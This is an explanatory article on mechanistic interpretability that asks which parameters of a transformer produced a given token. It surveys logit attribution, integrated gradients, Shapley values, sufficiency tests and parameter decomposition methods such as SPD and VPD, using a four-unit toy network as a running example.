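# Which parameters produced this token? What a complete weight-level explanation of one language model output would require

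## From stored weights to one emitted token

A language model is a computer program that continues text. It receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and scores every token in a fixed vocabulary by how well it would come next. Software around the model then picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the computation again. The model calculates the scores from the input and its parameters, or weights, which are numbers set during training and then kept the same for every input. Small models have millions of weights and the largest have trillions.

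Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out how such networks arrive at their outputs. Nanda, in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, describes it as reverse engineering the learned weights into algorithms that a person can follow. But most of the work has studied the intermediate results that a network computes on the way to its output. In *Paper Summary*, an account of its own research, the interpretability company Goodfire points out that reading these results does not immediately explain the computations behind them. This raises the question of which of a model's stored parameters produced a particular token.

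This differs from the more common question of which words in the prompt mattered. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a course unit on that question, uses the prompt "The capital of France is", where the standard methods identify "France" as the word that led to the answer "Paris". This result does not show which weights the model used to get from "France" to "Paris".

### One forward pass

A forward pass is a single run of the computation from input tokens to scores. Nearly all current language models use a design called the transformer, and a small one with published dimensions can illustrate the steps. For *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) trained a four-layer transformer with about 67 million parameters to decompose its weights.

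The pass begins by looking up each input token's embedding, a row of 768 numbers. The model stores one such row for each of the 50,277 tokens in its vocabulary. The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, a vector of 768 numbers kept at each position. Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result to it rather than replacing it. At any depth, the stream is therefore the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all previous layers, as *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes.

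A layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between positions, and it consists of several heads (six per layer in this model) that work in parallel and add their results separately. For each head:

1. A query matrix turns the stream at the current position into a short vector of 128 numbers, the query, and a key matrix does the same for the current position and every earlier one, which gives the keys.
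2. The dot product of the query with each key gives a score for each position. A function called softmax, which exponentiates the scores and divides by their total, turns them into fractions that add up to one.
3. A value matrix computes a further vector at each position, and the head averages these vectors in the proportions just found.
4. An output matrix expands the average to 768 numbers, which the head adds to the stream at the current position.

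Query and key weights determine where information comes from, and value and output weights determine what information moves and in what form. Elhage and colleagues treat these as two separable operations.

The other part of the layer is the multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, which works on one position at a time. One matrix maps the 768 numbers of the stream to 3,072 hidden units, a nonlinear function acts on each unit, and a second matrix maps the result back to 768 numbers. The simplest nonlinear function in use is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The model of Bushnaq and colleagues uses GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU. Without a nonlinear function, the two matrices could be multiplied into one, making the hidden units unnecessary.

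Transformers also normalise the stream before passing it to a layer. The common version, RMSNorm, divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and multiplies each entry by a learned weight. The divisor depends on everything that earlier layers have added to the stream, so one layer's contribution changes the scale of all the others. Elhage and colleagues left normalisation out of their analysis. They also left MLPs out of most of it, and reported much less success with them. Their sum over paths through the network is therefore exact for simplified models but needs further assumptions for full ones.

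After the last layer, the model computes the dot product of the normalised stream at the final position with each row of the unembedding matrix, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. Each result is a logit, the score of one candidate token. A final softmax turns the logits into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each logit by the sum of the exponentials of all the logits.

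The four layers hold 24 matrices, which together contain about 28 million weights. The remaining weights, about 39 million and more than half of the total, are in the vocabulary table, which this model uses for both embedding and unembedding. The model therefore uses the row for "crown" at the start of a pass if the word is in the prompt, and at the end of every pass to score "crown" as a continuation.

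### Parameters as a program, activations as its variables

Every number that the forward pass computes is an activation, including the entries of the stream, the queries and keys, and the values of the hidden units. An activation is specific to one input and one position, whereas the weights are the same for all of them. Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compares the parameters to a compiled computer program, the network's architecture to the machine that runs it, and the activations to the contents of memory while it runs. A weight specifies only how one activation affects a later one. Understanding it therefore requires knowing what both activations represent, just as understanding the line of code y = x + 5 requires knowing what x and y stand for.

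Olah takes some encouragement from comparing a network's parameters to a compiled program. The number of possible inputs to a network grows exponentially with input size, so nobody can understand the network by going through them all. But the parameters, like a program, are a finite description of what the network does with every input, and programmers do eventually make sense of very large compiled programs.

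A conventional program executes some of its instructions on any one run and skips others, and a debugger can list which ones ran. An ordinary transformer has no such branches. Apart from the embedding rows of tokens that do not occur in the input, every weight multiplies something on every pass, so a list of the weights that ran would include nearly all of them. But many of these multiplications have no effect on the output. According to Bushnaq and colleagues, this can happen because the weights respond only to directions in the residual stream that are absent on this input, or because they feed a ReLU unit whose output is zero. A useful answer therefore has to separate the weights that affected the token from those that were only used in the computation, which requires a criterion for what counts as an effect.

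### What the question leaves open

The weights and the input determine a probability for every possible next token, but not which token is emitted. In ordinary use, software divides the logits by a setting called temperature, which sharpens or flattens the distribution, and then draws a token at random. Suppose a model gives one token a probability of 60% and another 10%, and the draw lands on the second. The weights account for the 10% probability but not for the outcome of the draw. Explanations of single tokens mostly avoid this difficulty by assuming greedy decoding (temperature zero), where the software always takes the token with the highest logit. They also take the preceding text as given, even when the model generated that text by the same random draws.

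Greedy decoding does not always produce the same output from the same prompt. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) reports an experiment in which a large open Qwen model answered the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and gave 80 different responses. All 1,000 runs matched for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, in a sentence about Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

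This happens because computers store numbers with limited precision, so rounding can make the result of a long sum depend on the order of the additions. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Researchers disagree about why the order varies between identical requests. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) attributes it to the scheduling of parallel threads on the graphics chip. Thinking Machines Lab argues that thread timing plays no part in a normal forward pass, and that the order varies with the batch, the set of requests from different users that a server processes together. The software splits its sums differently for different batch sizes, which depend on how busy the server is, and users can't control that. The evidence favours this second account. When Thinking Machines Lab used routines that add in the same order whatever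 the batch, all thousand responses were identical. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) reports that when each test sequence was run alone twice, no token changed in any valid run. Hardware also matters, since Yuan and colleagues found different outputs across types and numbers of chips.

Whether rounding can change a given token depends on the margin, the logit of one token minus the logit of a named rival. Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026) measured five open models in *MarginGate* and found that batching changed the token on 0.3 to 1.3% of steps, typically where the two leading candidates were nearly level. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found 62 changed tokens in 32,640 steps of a model with half a billion parameters, all among the 4.3% of steps where the leading token was ahead by less than 0.05. In a separate comparison of number formats, 320 of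 the same model's tokens changed in bfloat16, the coarse 16-bit format common in deployment, 45 in the finer float16, and none in 32-bit arithmetic. Yuan and colleagues report a case where "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run, a margin of about an eighth of a logit, and "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64% in another.

The exact rates will differ outside these small and medium-sized models, but it is fairly clear that an explanation can ignore rounding when a token wins by a margin of 2. At a near tie, rounding is one of the causes, and the weights explain only why the two tokens were close. The intermediate results appear to be more stable than the token. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) confirms an earlier finding that batch size leaves activations at prompt positions largely unchanged. Explaining a logit or a margin is therefore safer than explaining why a token appeared.

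An explanation must also specify the positions at which a weight contributed, because the same matrices act at every position in the text. With an input of 512 tokens, a single weight in the first layer's value matrix takes part in 512 separate computations, and attention can carry the results of any of them forward to the position that yields the next token. In the last layer, earlier positions can affect that token only through their keys and values, not through their MLP outputs. Serving software keeps keys and values from earlier rounds in memory instead of recomputing them, so counting only the multiplications in the final round would miss most of what the weights contributed. To track where each weight matters, Bushnaq and colleagues estimate the importance of each piece of a weight matrix separately at every position.

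Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their weights for each token. A layer in such a model has many alternative MLPs, called experts, each with its own weights, and a small set of router weights determines which few run. The Qwen model in the Feynman experiment, Qwen3-235B-A22B, has 235 billion parameters, of which about 22 billion are active for any one token. One can therefore rule out many weights at a given position by checking which experts ran. This helps less than the figures suggest, because routing differs from position to position, so a long prompt may use far more than 22 billion weights before the final token. It also leaves open which of the 22 billion weights active at the last position produced the token. The router weights need an explanation too, since a different choice of experts could have given a different token.

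Last, "why this token?" has no definite answer until someone names the alternative, because softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Logits of 5 and 3 give the same odds as 105 and 103, so a weight that raised every logit equally could have a large effect on the emitted token's logit and none on the choice. In Goodfire's worked example, the prompt is "the princess lost her crown" and the question is why the model predicts "her" rather than "his". Goodfire's researchers traced two pathways, one that carries a signal of femaleness forward from "princess" and one that detects the verb "lost" and raises pronouns of the right grammatical kind. The first should account for most of the preference for "her" over "his", but the second would presumably matter much more if the alternative were "the". One can also compare a token with the whole vocabulary by explaining its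 log-probability, but then every other token is an alternative to some degree and every row of the unembedding is part of the answer.

### A network with four units

A network small enough to work through by hand helps distinguish these matters. It feeds one activation, with value 2, to four ReLU units. Each unit has a read weight, which multiplies the incoming activation, and a write weight, which determines how much the unit's output changes token A's margin over token B. The network has eight parameters.

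| Unit | Read weight | Input × read weight | After ReLU | Write weight | Contribution to the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | −4 | −8 |
| 4 | −1 | −2 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The contributions add up to a margin of 2, so the network emits A under greedy decoding. With sampling at temperature 1, and only A and its competitor in the vocabulary, it would emit A about 88% of the time. The network has no attention, normalisation, multiple positions or rounding, so nothing about the computation is hidden or uncertain.

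Even so, people can disagree about which of the eight numbers produced A. Unit 4 has the largest write weight but contributes nothing, because its read weight makes it inactive on this input. Unit 3 has the largest effect, but it works against A. Unit 2 helps A, although unit 1 would put A ahead on its own. Unit 1's contribution of 6 is the product of two weights and an activation, so it is hard to attribute to the weights alone.

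Researchers mean at least four things by a complete answer. It can be a list of shares, one for each parameter or group of parameters, that add up to the output score, as 6, 4, −8 and 0 add up to 2. Bushnaq and colleagues mean something closer to a sufficient set, the smallest collection of parameters that still gives the output when the others are removed. Olah's essay points towards a graph in which the nodes are features (directions in activation space that each appear to represent one recognisable thing) and the weights are the links between them. Others would rather change the model, training it from the start so that only a few weights are involved in any one output.

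## Shares of the logit that add up to the whole

One way to explain a logit completely is to give every part of the model a signed share of it, so that the shares sum to the logit. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, call this requirement completeness. Their version requires the shares to sum to the difference between the output and the output at a baseline, a reference state normally chosen so that its score is close to zero.

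Because the shares add up to the logit, anyone can check the sum and measure how much an incomplete explanation leaves out. The shares keep their signs, so they show which parts lowered the token's logit as well as which parts raised it. They can also be summed over groups, which lets a reader look at whole layers before splitting an interesting one into heads and units. Nobody has to decide beforehand which parts are relevant. The approach also suits transformers because the residual stream is already a sum.

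### Splitting the logit by component

The standard method is direct logit attribution, which takes three steps:

1. Run the model on the prompt and record the vector that each head and each MLP adds to the stream at the final position, along with the embedding there.
2. Rescale each of these vectors as the final normalisation rescaled their sum, using the divisor from that run.
3. Take the dot product of each result with the unembedding row of the emitted token. To explain a margin, use the difference between the rows of the two tokens.

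The dot product of a sum is the sum of the dot products, so the shares add up to the logit exactly. They can be split further, since an MLP's output is itself a sum over its hidden units and a head's output is a sum over the positions it attended to. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) uses the split by position to trace logits back to words in the prompt. By the middle layers each position holds a mixture of several words, so the paper divides each position's share in proportion to the estimated mixture. If one position adds 10 to the logit and another adds 4, a word that makes up half of the first and a quarter of the second gets a share of 5 + 1 = 6. These shares identified the grammatically decisive word more reliably than gradient and erasure methods did. That result is encouraging, but the comparison tests agreement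 with a grammarian's expectations, and a model may rely on other cues.

The second step treats the divisor as a constant, although it depends on every component. For example, in a stream with two entries, one component might write (3, 0) and another (0, 4). If normalisation divides by the vector's length, the divisor is 5. If the margin is the first entry after normalisation, it equals 0.6, and direct logit attribution gives all of it to the first component. But without the second component, the length would be 3 and the margin would be 1, so the second component lowers the margin by 0.4 despite having a share of zero.

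In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters by comparing each attention head's share in GPT-2 Small with its direct effect. They found the direct effect by subtracting the head's output from the final stream and normalising again. Over 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens, the discrepancy averaged 49% of the size of the direct effect. They then fine-tuned GPT-2 models to work with a constant divisor, which slightly reduced prediction accuracy and brought the discrepancy to zero. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) had found that the two measures gave essentially the same picture and differed only in magnitude. This may reassure someone who wants to rank components, but it helps less if the sizes of the shares are meant to be the answer.

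Direct logit attribution divides the logit only among the components that write to the residual stream. Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions*, carried an exact sum through the whole network. They kept a separate vector for each input token, plus one for everything that belongs to no token, and passed all of them through every layer. Attention and normalisation act linearly on these vectors once the attention proportions and divisors are fixed at their values from the actual run. They replaced the nonlinear function in each MLP unit with its tangent line at the value the unit received. For example, a GELU unit that receives 1 outputs about 0.84, and the tangent there has a slope of 1.08 and an intercept of −0.24. The slope multiplies each token's part of the input, and the intercept goes into the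 leftover vector. The sum is exact only for this input, because the tangent is only guaranteed to match the function at the value where it was taken.

Fixing the attention proportions also gives query and key weights no share, although they determine which positions a head reads from. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) partly fills this gap by dividing a single attention proportion among the upstream contributions to the attention scores. It scales all the scores up from zero and sums the effects along the way. With ten positions, zero scores give each position 0.1, so a proportion of 0.7 leaves 0.6 to divide. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, take the proportions as given and measure how far each token's value vector points in the direction of the attention output. These signed shares sum to one. In four models of 7 to 8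 billion parameters, they predicted the damage from deleting tokens better than the attention proportions did, though the main comparison left out "sink" tokens, which attract a lot of attention and carry little meaning.

### Splitting it among the weights

None of this yet assigns a share to an individual weight. In the four-unit network, unit 1's contribution of 6 has to be divided between its read weight of 1 and its write weight of 3. The simplest way to score a weight is to multiply it by its gradient, the rate at which the output changes when only that weight changes. Unit 1's write weight has a gradient of 2, the activation it multiplies, so it scores 2 × 3 = 6. Its read weight has a gradient of 2 × 3 = 6 and scores 6 × 1 = 6, so each weight gets the unit's whole contribution.

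| Unit | Gradient × weight, read | Gradient × weight, write | Integrated gradients, read | Integrated gradients, write |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | −8 | −8 | −4 | −4 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Layer total | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Each layer gets the entire margin of 2, so the two layers' scores double count it and sum to 4. With 20 such layers, the scores would sum to 20 times the logit. *Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow* (2020) proves that in a feedforward network with ReLU or similar units, any set of parameters that cuts every route from input to output gets the same total. *Conservation Law Breaking at the Edge of Stability* (2026) derives the equality between layers from a symmetry. Doubling all the read weights and halving all the write weights doesn't change the network's output for any input, so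 the output contains no information about which layer contributed more.

Integrated gradients avoids the double counting. Sundararajan and colleagues designed it for inputs, but the formula works equally well with parameters. It moves all the weights in a straight line from their baseline values θ′ to their trained values θ and averages the gradient along the way:

share of θᵢ = (θᵢ − θᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂θᵢ(θ′ + t(θ − θ′)) dt

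Here F is the logit or margin, and t runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the trained model. At each small step, the formula divides the change in output among the weights that moved. The shares therefore sum to F(θ) − F(θ′), a property called completeness. Averaging the gradient along the path also helps where the output has levelled off. In an example from Sundararajan and colleagues, a function rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, so the gradient at the endpoint is zero even though the variable caused the entire rise. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) notes that unequal weighting generally breaks completeness, so every point on the path has to count equally.

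In the four-unit network, the obvious baseline sets all eight weights to zero. At a fraction t of the way from this baseline to the trained weights, both layers have t times their trained weights, and the margin is 2t². Each gradient is t times its final value. Because t averages one half over the path, each layer's share is 1 and the total is 2.

The shares now add up to the logit, but the split between layers is uninformative. In a ReLU network with L layers and no biases, scaling every weight by t multiplies the output by t^L and each gradient by t^(L − 1), which averages 1/L as t goes from 0 to 1. Every layer therefore gets 1/L of the logit, whether it does most of the computation or only copies its input. Within a layer, each weight's share is its gradient times its value, divided by L.

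Biases and residual connections break this equality, and normalisation makes the shares of many weights cancel out. Multiplying all the weights that write to the residual stream (the embedding, the attention output matrices and the second matrix of each MLP) by the same factor scales the whole stream, but each normalisation divides the factor out again. The logits stay the same, so the shares of these weights must sum to practically zero for any token, assuming no biases and a separate unembedding table. Direct logit attribution treats the divisor as fixed, so it assigns the whole logit to the embedding and the components that these same weights belong to.

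### Baselines and Shapley values

The shares depend on the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that blame always involves comparison with a case where the cause is absent, and for images they suggest a black picture. It is less clear what an absent weight is. A network with all its weights at zero gives every token the same probability, so it is at least a neutral baseline. But suppose the baseline is instead an earlier checkpoint of the four-unit network, a copy saved during training, that differs only in unit 3's write weight, which was −5 instead of −4. The checkpoint's margin was 0, so the share of unit 3's write weight is 2, the entire margin. With the zero baseline, its share was −4. Both numbers are correct, because the weight works against A but the latest change to it put A ahead.

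*Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) uses a checkpoint in this way, comparing a fine-tuned model with its base model. The baseline is then a working network, but the answer covers only what fine-tuning changed and doesn't explain any part of the logit that the base model already produced.

The shares depend on the path from baseline to trained weights as well as on the endpoints. Shapley values, which come from game theory, replace the straight line with an average over orderings. The weights are switched from baseline to trained values one at a time, and each weight's share is the change in output when it is switched, averaged over all possible orders. The shares still sum to the total. In the four-unit network they equal those of integrated gradients, because a unit contributes nothing until both of its weights are switched, and each weight is switched second in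 half the orders, so each gets half of the unit's contribution.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values can give different shares when two weights feed the same unit. Suppose one read weight brings in +3 and another −2, so that the ReLU passes on 1, and the write weight is 1. Integrated gradients from zero gives the three weights 1.5, −1 and 0.5. Shapley values give them 5/6, −2/3 and 5/6, because in some orders the +3 is switched on without the −2. Both sets sum to 1. Sundararajan and colleagues, comparing the two methods on a similar case, write that preferring either result seems somewhat subjective. They give a proof that singles out integrated gradients among methods that follow one path, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that others have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness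 claims, and offer four other sets of axioms that do single it out. Someone who doesn't already accept one of those sets has little reason to treat the resulting shares as the true ones.

Exact Shapley values would take too much computation anyway. With n weights there are 2ⁿ combinations to run, a number with about 20 million digits for the 67-million-parameter model of Bushnaq and colleagues. Estimating the values by sampling orderings of the weights would take 67 million forward passes per ordering, and a reliable estimate needs many orderings. Integrated gradients needs only 20 to 300 gradient evaluations, though its designers made that estimate for inputs. Treating each of the model's 24 layer matrices as one unit would reduce the Shapley combinations to about 17 million, but would only show which matrices mattered. Most of the combinations would also be networks with large parts missing,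 whose behaviour may reveal little about the intact one.

### Counting the components behind a token

The most detailed recent attempt to explain single tokens by shares, Oskin's *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), assigns the shares to components. Oskin trained a 12-layer model with the GPT-2 Small design and divided it into 46,080 components, each a single MLP unit or a single channel of an attention head. A component's share is its activation times the projection of its write weights onto the direction that raises the emitted token's logit. The shares sum exactly to the components' combined contribution, which excludes the embedding's. For 115 predictions to which the model gave a probability of at least 0.3, Oskin then counted how many components, starting with the largest shares, were needed to reach 90% of the total.

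The number of components needed depended on how the total was defined. The median was 53 with the signed sum, 11,974 with only the positive shares, and 23,971, about half the model, with absolute values. The four-unit network shows the same effect. Its signed total is 2, and unit 1 alone exceeds 90% of that. The positive shares total 10, and reaching 90% takes units 1 and 2. The absolute values total 18, and reaching 90% takes units 1, 2 and 3.

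The gap is so wide because contributions cancel. In Oskin's model, the shares pushing against the token typically totaled 20 times the net result, and the median across 18 models was seven times. Oskin argues that the cancelling mass is mostly upkeep and can be set aside. The evidence is that a linear map of the incoming stream, the same for every input, accounted for 74% of what a typical layer adds, and that a search for components devoted to suppressing the runner-up token found none. So most of the 46,080 components plausibly have no particular connection with the token. But a cancelled share can still be important. In the four-unit network, removing unit 3 would raise the margin from 2 to 10, even though unit 3 drops out of the signed count.

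Oskin also set the 4, 16 or 64 components with the largest shares to zero and recomputed the rest of the model. The token's logit fell by only 42 to 50% of the sum of those components' shares, because the remaining components changed their outputs and made up for about half of the expected drop. The shares were more reliable for ranking components than for predicting the size of the drop. Removing the top 13 was enough to change the token in the median case, while removing the same number at random rarely changed it.

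Some of the bias systematically favors later layers. The later half of the layers got about twice as much direct credit as the earlier half, yet removing the top 16 components from each half changed the token almost equally often, in 32% and 29% of cases. Late components write directly to the output, but early ones often affect it by changing what later ones do, and direct credit does not count that effect. A short list of shares is also not in itself a sign of a good explanation. In a badly broken model from one failed training run, a single component accounted for 90% of the prediction.

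### Shares and counterfactuals

An exact sum describes one run of the model. People who ask which weights produced a token usually also want to know what would have happened if those weights had been different, and the shares don't reliably predict this even when nothing is hidden. Setting unit 1's write weight to zero lowers the margin by 6, which gradient times weight predicts correctly, while integrated gradients predicts 3. Setting both of unit 1's weights to zero also lowers the margin by 6, but this time integrated gradients is correct and gradient times weight predicts 12. Every method in this section gives unit 4 a share of zero, yet changing its read weight from −1 to 1 would raise the margin from 2 to 12, a larger effect than removing any other unit would have.

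The difficulty goes beyond small examples. Arora and colleagues cite a theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues (2024) that a complete and linear method can do no better than random guessing at predicting how a model would respond to local changes. A method is linear if the shares it assigns for a sum of two functions are the sums of their separate shares. Integrated gradients and Shapley values are both complete and linear.

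In practice, these shares often do much better than chance, but completeness doesn't seem to be the reason. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) scored input tokens by gradient size alone and didn't require the scores to sum to anything. In six models and on two datasets, deleting the tokens that their methods ranked highest lowered the probability of the correct next token at least as much as deleting those chosen by integrated gradients. For weights, Arora and colleagues compared a sampled form of integrated gradients with an ordering trained directly on the outcome of swapping weights. Each method chose 1% of the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model to return to their values before fine-tuning, to undo one learned behaviour and leave the rest intact. Both largely undid the behaviour, but the model's score on a separate instruction-following test fell from 74.7 to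 47.5 with the gradient-based choice and only to 71.7 with the trained one. The trained ordering had an obvious advantage, and the test concerned behaviour over many prompts instead of a single token. Still, the result suggests that testing changes directly is a better way to find out which weights to change.

The same applies to finding the parts that can produce a token by themselves. Oskin looked for small sets of components that still give the original token when all the others at that position are set to zero. A search that tested candidate sets by running the model found a working set for 115 of 150 sampled predictions, with a median size of eight. For the other 35, either the search failed or the embedding alone produced the token. Keeping the eight components with the largest shares gave the original token in only 7% of the 115.

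## The smallest set of parameters that suffices

Oskin's searches found sets of about eight components that produced the original token by themselves. Such a set is easy to check by deleting everything outside it and running the model again to see which token comes out. A set also avoids the problem of dividing credit into shares. In the four-unit network, no method convincingly divided unit 1's contribution of 6 between its read weight and its write weight. Unit 1 contributes nothing unless both weights are in place, so any set that relies on unit 1 contains both.

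Deleting everything else is a lenient test, though. Unit 1 alone gives a margin of 6 and unit 2 alone gives a margin of 4, so either unit's two weights are enough to produce A, and the two pairs share no weights. Both pairs fail when unit 3 is switched back on, because it lowers the margin by 8, to −2 or −4, and the network emits B. A stricter test varies the strength of each unit outside the set from zero to full, in any combination, and uses the whole range of resulting margins.

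| Units always kept | Lowest margin | Highest margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | 10 | A is not guaranteed |
| 2 | −4 | 10 | A is not guaranteed |
| 1 and 2 | 2 | 10 | Always A |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 2 | 2 | Always A, with the original margin |

Units 1 and 2 are therefore robustly sufficient for the token: they give A no matter which other units are removed, kept or partly kept. Preserving the margin of 2 also requires unit 3, because the margin rises to 10 without it. Unit 4 can be removed in either case. So four of the eight parameters produced A, and six produced the margin of 2.

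On this view, a complete explanation names the fewest parameters that suffice however much the others are shrunk. If a weight outside the set can shrink to any fraction of its value, along with any selection of the other weights outside the set, and the output never changes, it is hard to see how that weight helped produce the output. The test covers only shrinking, so it leaves out changes such as moving unit 4's read weight from −1 to 1, which would raise the margin to 12. That change would add a new computation to the network, and the explanation is meant to cover the computation that took place.

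Testing combinations matters because contributions can cancel. If unit 2's write weight were 2 instead of 1, it would contribute 8, offsetting unit 3's −8, and the margin would be 6. Deleting both units would leave the margin at 6, so unit 1 alone would pass a test that deletes all the other units at once. But deleting only unit 2 or only unit 3 would move the margin by 8. Bushnaq and colleagues count both such units as important.

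### A lookup table that passes the weaker test

The four units came ready-made, whereas a method for real models also has to find the parts. That freedom makes the weaker test nearly worthless, as a counterexample from Bushnaq and colleagues shows. For every text x in the training data, invent a separate parameter vector θₓ that makes the model give the right output on x:

f(x; θₓ) = f(x; θ)

Here θ is the model's parameter vector and f(x; θ) is its output on x. Each vector θₓ is labeled important on x and unimportant on every other text. One last vector, equal to θ minus the sum of the others, is labeled unimportant everywhere. The parts then sum to θ, each text needs only one part, and deleting all the others leaves the output on that text unchanged.

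This decomposition is a lookup table of the training data. Someone could construct it without looking inside the model, and it would explain nothing about new texts. The strict test rules it out because, on any text, the vectors invented for other texts must also be harmless when switched back on, and arbitrary vectors would almost certainly ruin the output.

Explanations that pass the strict test can also be combined. If one set of parts is robustly sufficient for one text and a second set is for another, their union is sufficient for both, because adding the second set only switches on parts outside the first, which the strict test already allows for, and the same holds in reverse. Sets that pass only the weaker test may not combine this way. For example, if unit 3 alone were the answer for some other input, combining it with unit 1 would give B on the original input. This is a good reason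 to use the strict test when building an account of a whole model from explanations of single tokens.

### Splitting the weights themselves

A single entry of a trained weight matrix is usually used in many computations, so keeping or deleting the whole entry is not very informative. Parameter decomposition therefore splits the entries by writing the matrix as a sum of matrices of the same shape, then tests which of these are needed for a given input.

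For example, the matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3) is the sum of two pieces, one with rows (2, 2) and (2, 2) and the other with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). On the input (1, 1), the first piece gives (4, 4) and the second gives (0, 0), so the second can shrink by any amount without changing the result. The network multiplied its input by the whole 3 in the top left corner, but only the 2 from the first piece was needed.

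Both pieces in this example have rank one, meaning that each is the product of one column and one row:

W ≈ Σ U_c V_cᵀ

Each term of the sum is a subcomponent. It takes the dot product of the incoming activations with V_c, its read direction, and multiplies U_c, its write direction, by the result. A matrix may have more subcomponents than rows or columns. This allows for superposition, where a layer performs more computations than it has dimensions by letting them overlap slightly.

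The method has gone through three versions. The first, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), appeared in January 2025. It trained a collection of components, each as large as the network, and used gradients to estimate how much each one mattered on a given input. It then summed the k highest-scoring components, ran the network with that sum as its parameters, and trained the components to reproduce the original output. Further penalties made all the components add up to the network's parameters and kept each component's rank low.

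Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, describe three problems with APD. A hundred components take a hundred times the memory of the original network. The method works only for a narrow range of settings, and one of these is k, the number of components an input needs, which nobody knows in advance for a real model. It also relies on gradients, which are often a poor guide to what would happen if a component were missing, a weakness that shares have too.

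Their replacement, SPD, came out in June 2025. It uses rank-one subcomponents, which are much smaller, and tests their importance by removing them instead of estimating it from gradients. It recovered the known mechanisms in several toy networks, including some where APD had failed. The third version, adVersarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD), was first published in May 2026. Bushnaq and colleagues applied it to all the layers of a small language model. They also mention local loss landscape decomposition (L3D), a related method that doesn't rely on ablation.

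VPD looks for components with four properties:

- Parameter faithfulness: the components add up to the model's parameters.
- Minimality: any one input needs as few components as possible.
- Mechanistic faithfulness: every selection of components that includes the needed ones gives the model's output.
- Simplicity: each component uses as little computational machinery as possible.

APD and SPD had listed only three, without mechanistic faithfulness as a separate requirement. It corresponds to robust sufficiency in the four-unit network.

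### Importance, masks and an adversary

Each subcomponent gets a causal importance g between 0 and 1 at every position of every input. A subcomponent with g = 0 should be able to shrink by any amount without affecting the output, while one with g = 1 has to stay whole. Measuring g directly would take far too many runs, so VPD trains a second network to predict it from the model's activations.

The importance determines how far a subcomponent may shrink during a test. VPD multiplies each subcomponent by a mask m:

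m = g + (1 − g) × r

The number r can be anything from 0 to 1. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 always gets a mask of 1, one with an importance of 0.4 gets a mask between 0.4 and 1, and one with an importance of 0 can get any mask at all. Summing the masked subcomponents gives a new set of matrices, W′(r). The ideal is that the model's output stays about the same for every possible choice of r:

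f(x; W′(r)) ≈ f(x; W) for all r

Any difference between the original matrix and the sum of its subcomponents is treated as an additional part whose importance is zero, so it must be dispensable on every input.

Nobody can test every r, because there are infinitely many. SPD draws r at random, so that every combination has some chance of being tested. VPD also runs an adversary, an optimiser that changes r step by step in whichever direction damages the output most. An adversary can find much more damage than random draws do. Suppose that 100 subcomponents judged unimportant each change a margin by 0.1, half of them upwards and half downwards. Keeping or deleting them all leaves the margin unchanged, and random masks typically move it by about 0.3. An adversary that deletes all those that raise the margin and keeps all those that lower it reduces the margin by 5, which is enough to overturn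 a margin of 2. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained with random masks alone, they found that an adversary could make the output worse than random.

Training adjusts the subcomponents and the importance network together to minimise a weighted sum of five losses.

| Loss | Formula | Weight | What it encourages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random reconstruction | average of D(f(x; W), f(x; W′(r))), r drawn at random | 0.5 | Mechanistic faithfulness |
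| Adversarial reconstruction | maximum over r of the same average | 0.5 | Mechanistic faithfulness |
| Importance minimality | (1/BT) Σ gᵖ | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | Minimality |
| Frequency minimality | (1/BT) Σ gᵖ log₂(1 + s_c) | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | Simplicity |
| Remainder | (1/N) Σ (W − Σ U_c V_cᵀ)² | 10⁷ | Parameter faithfulness |

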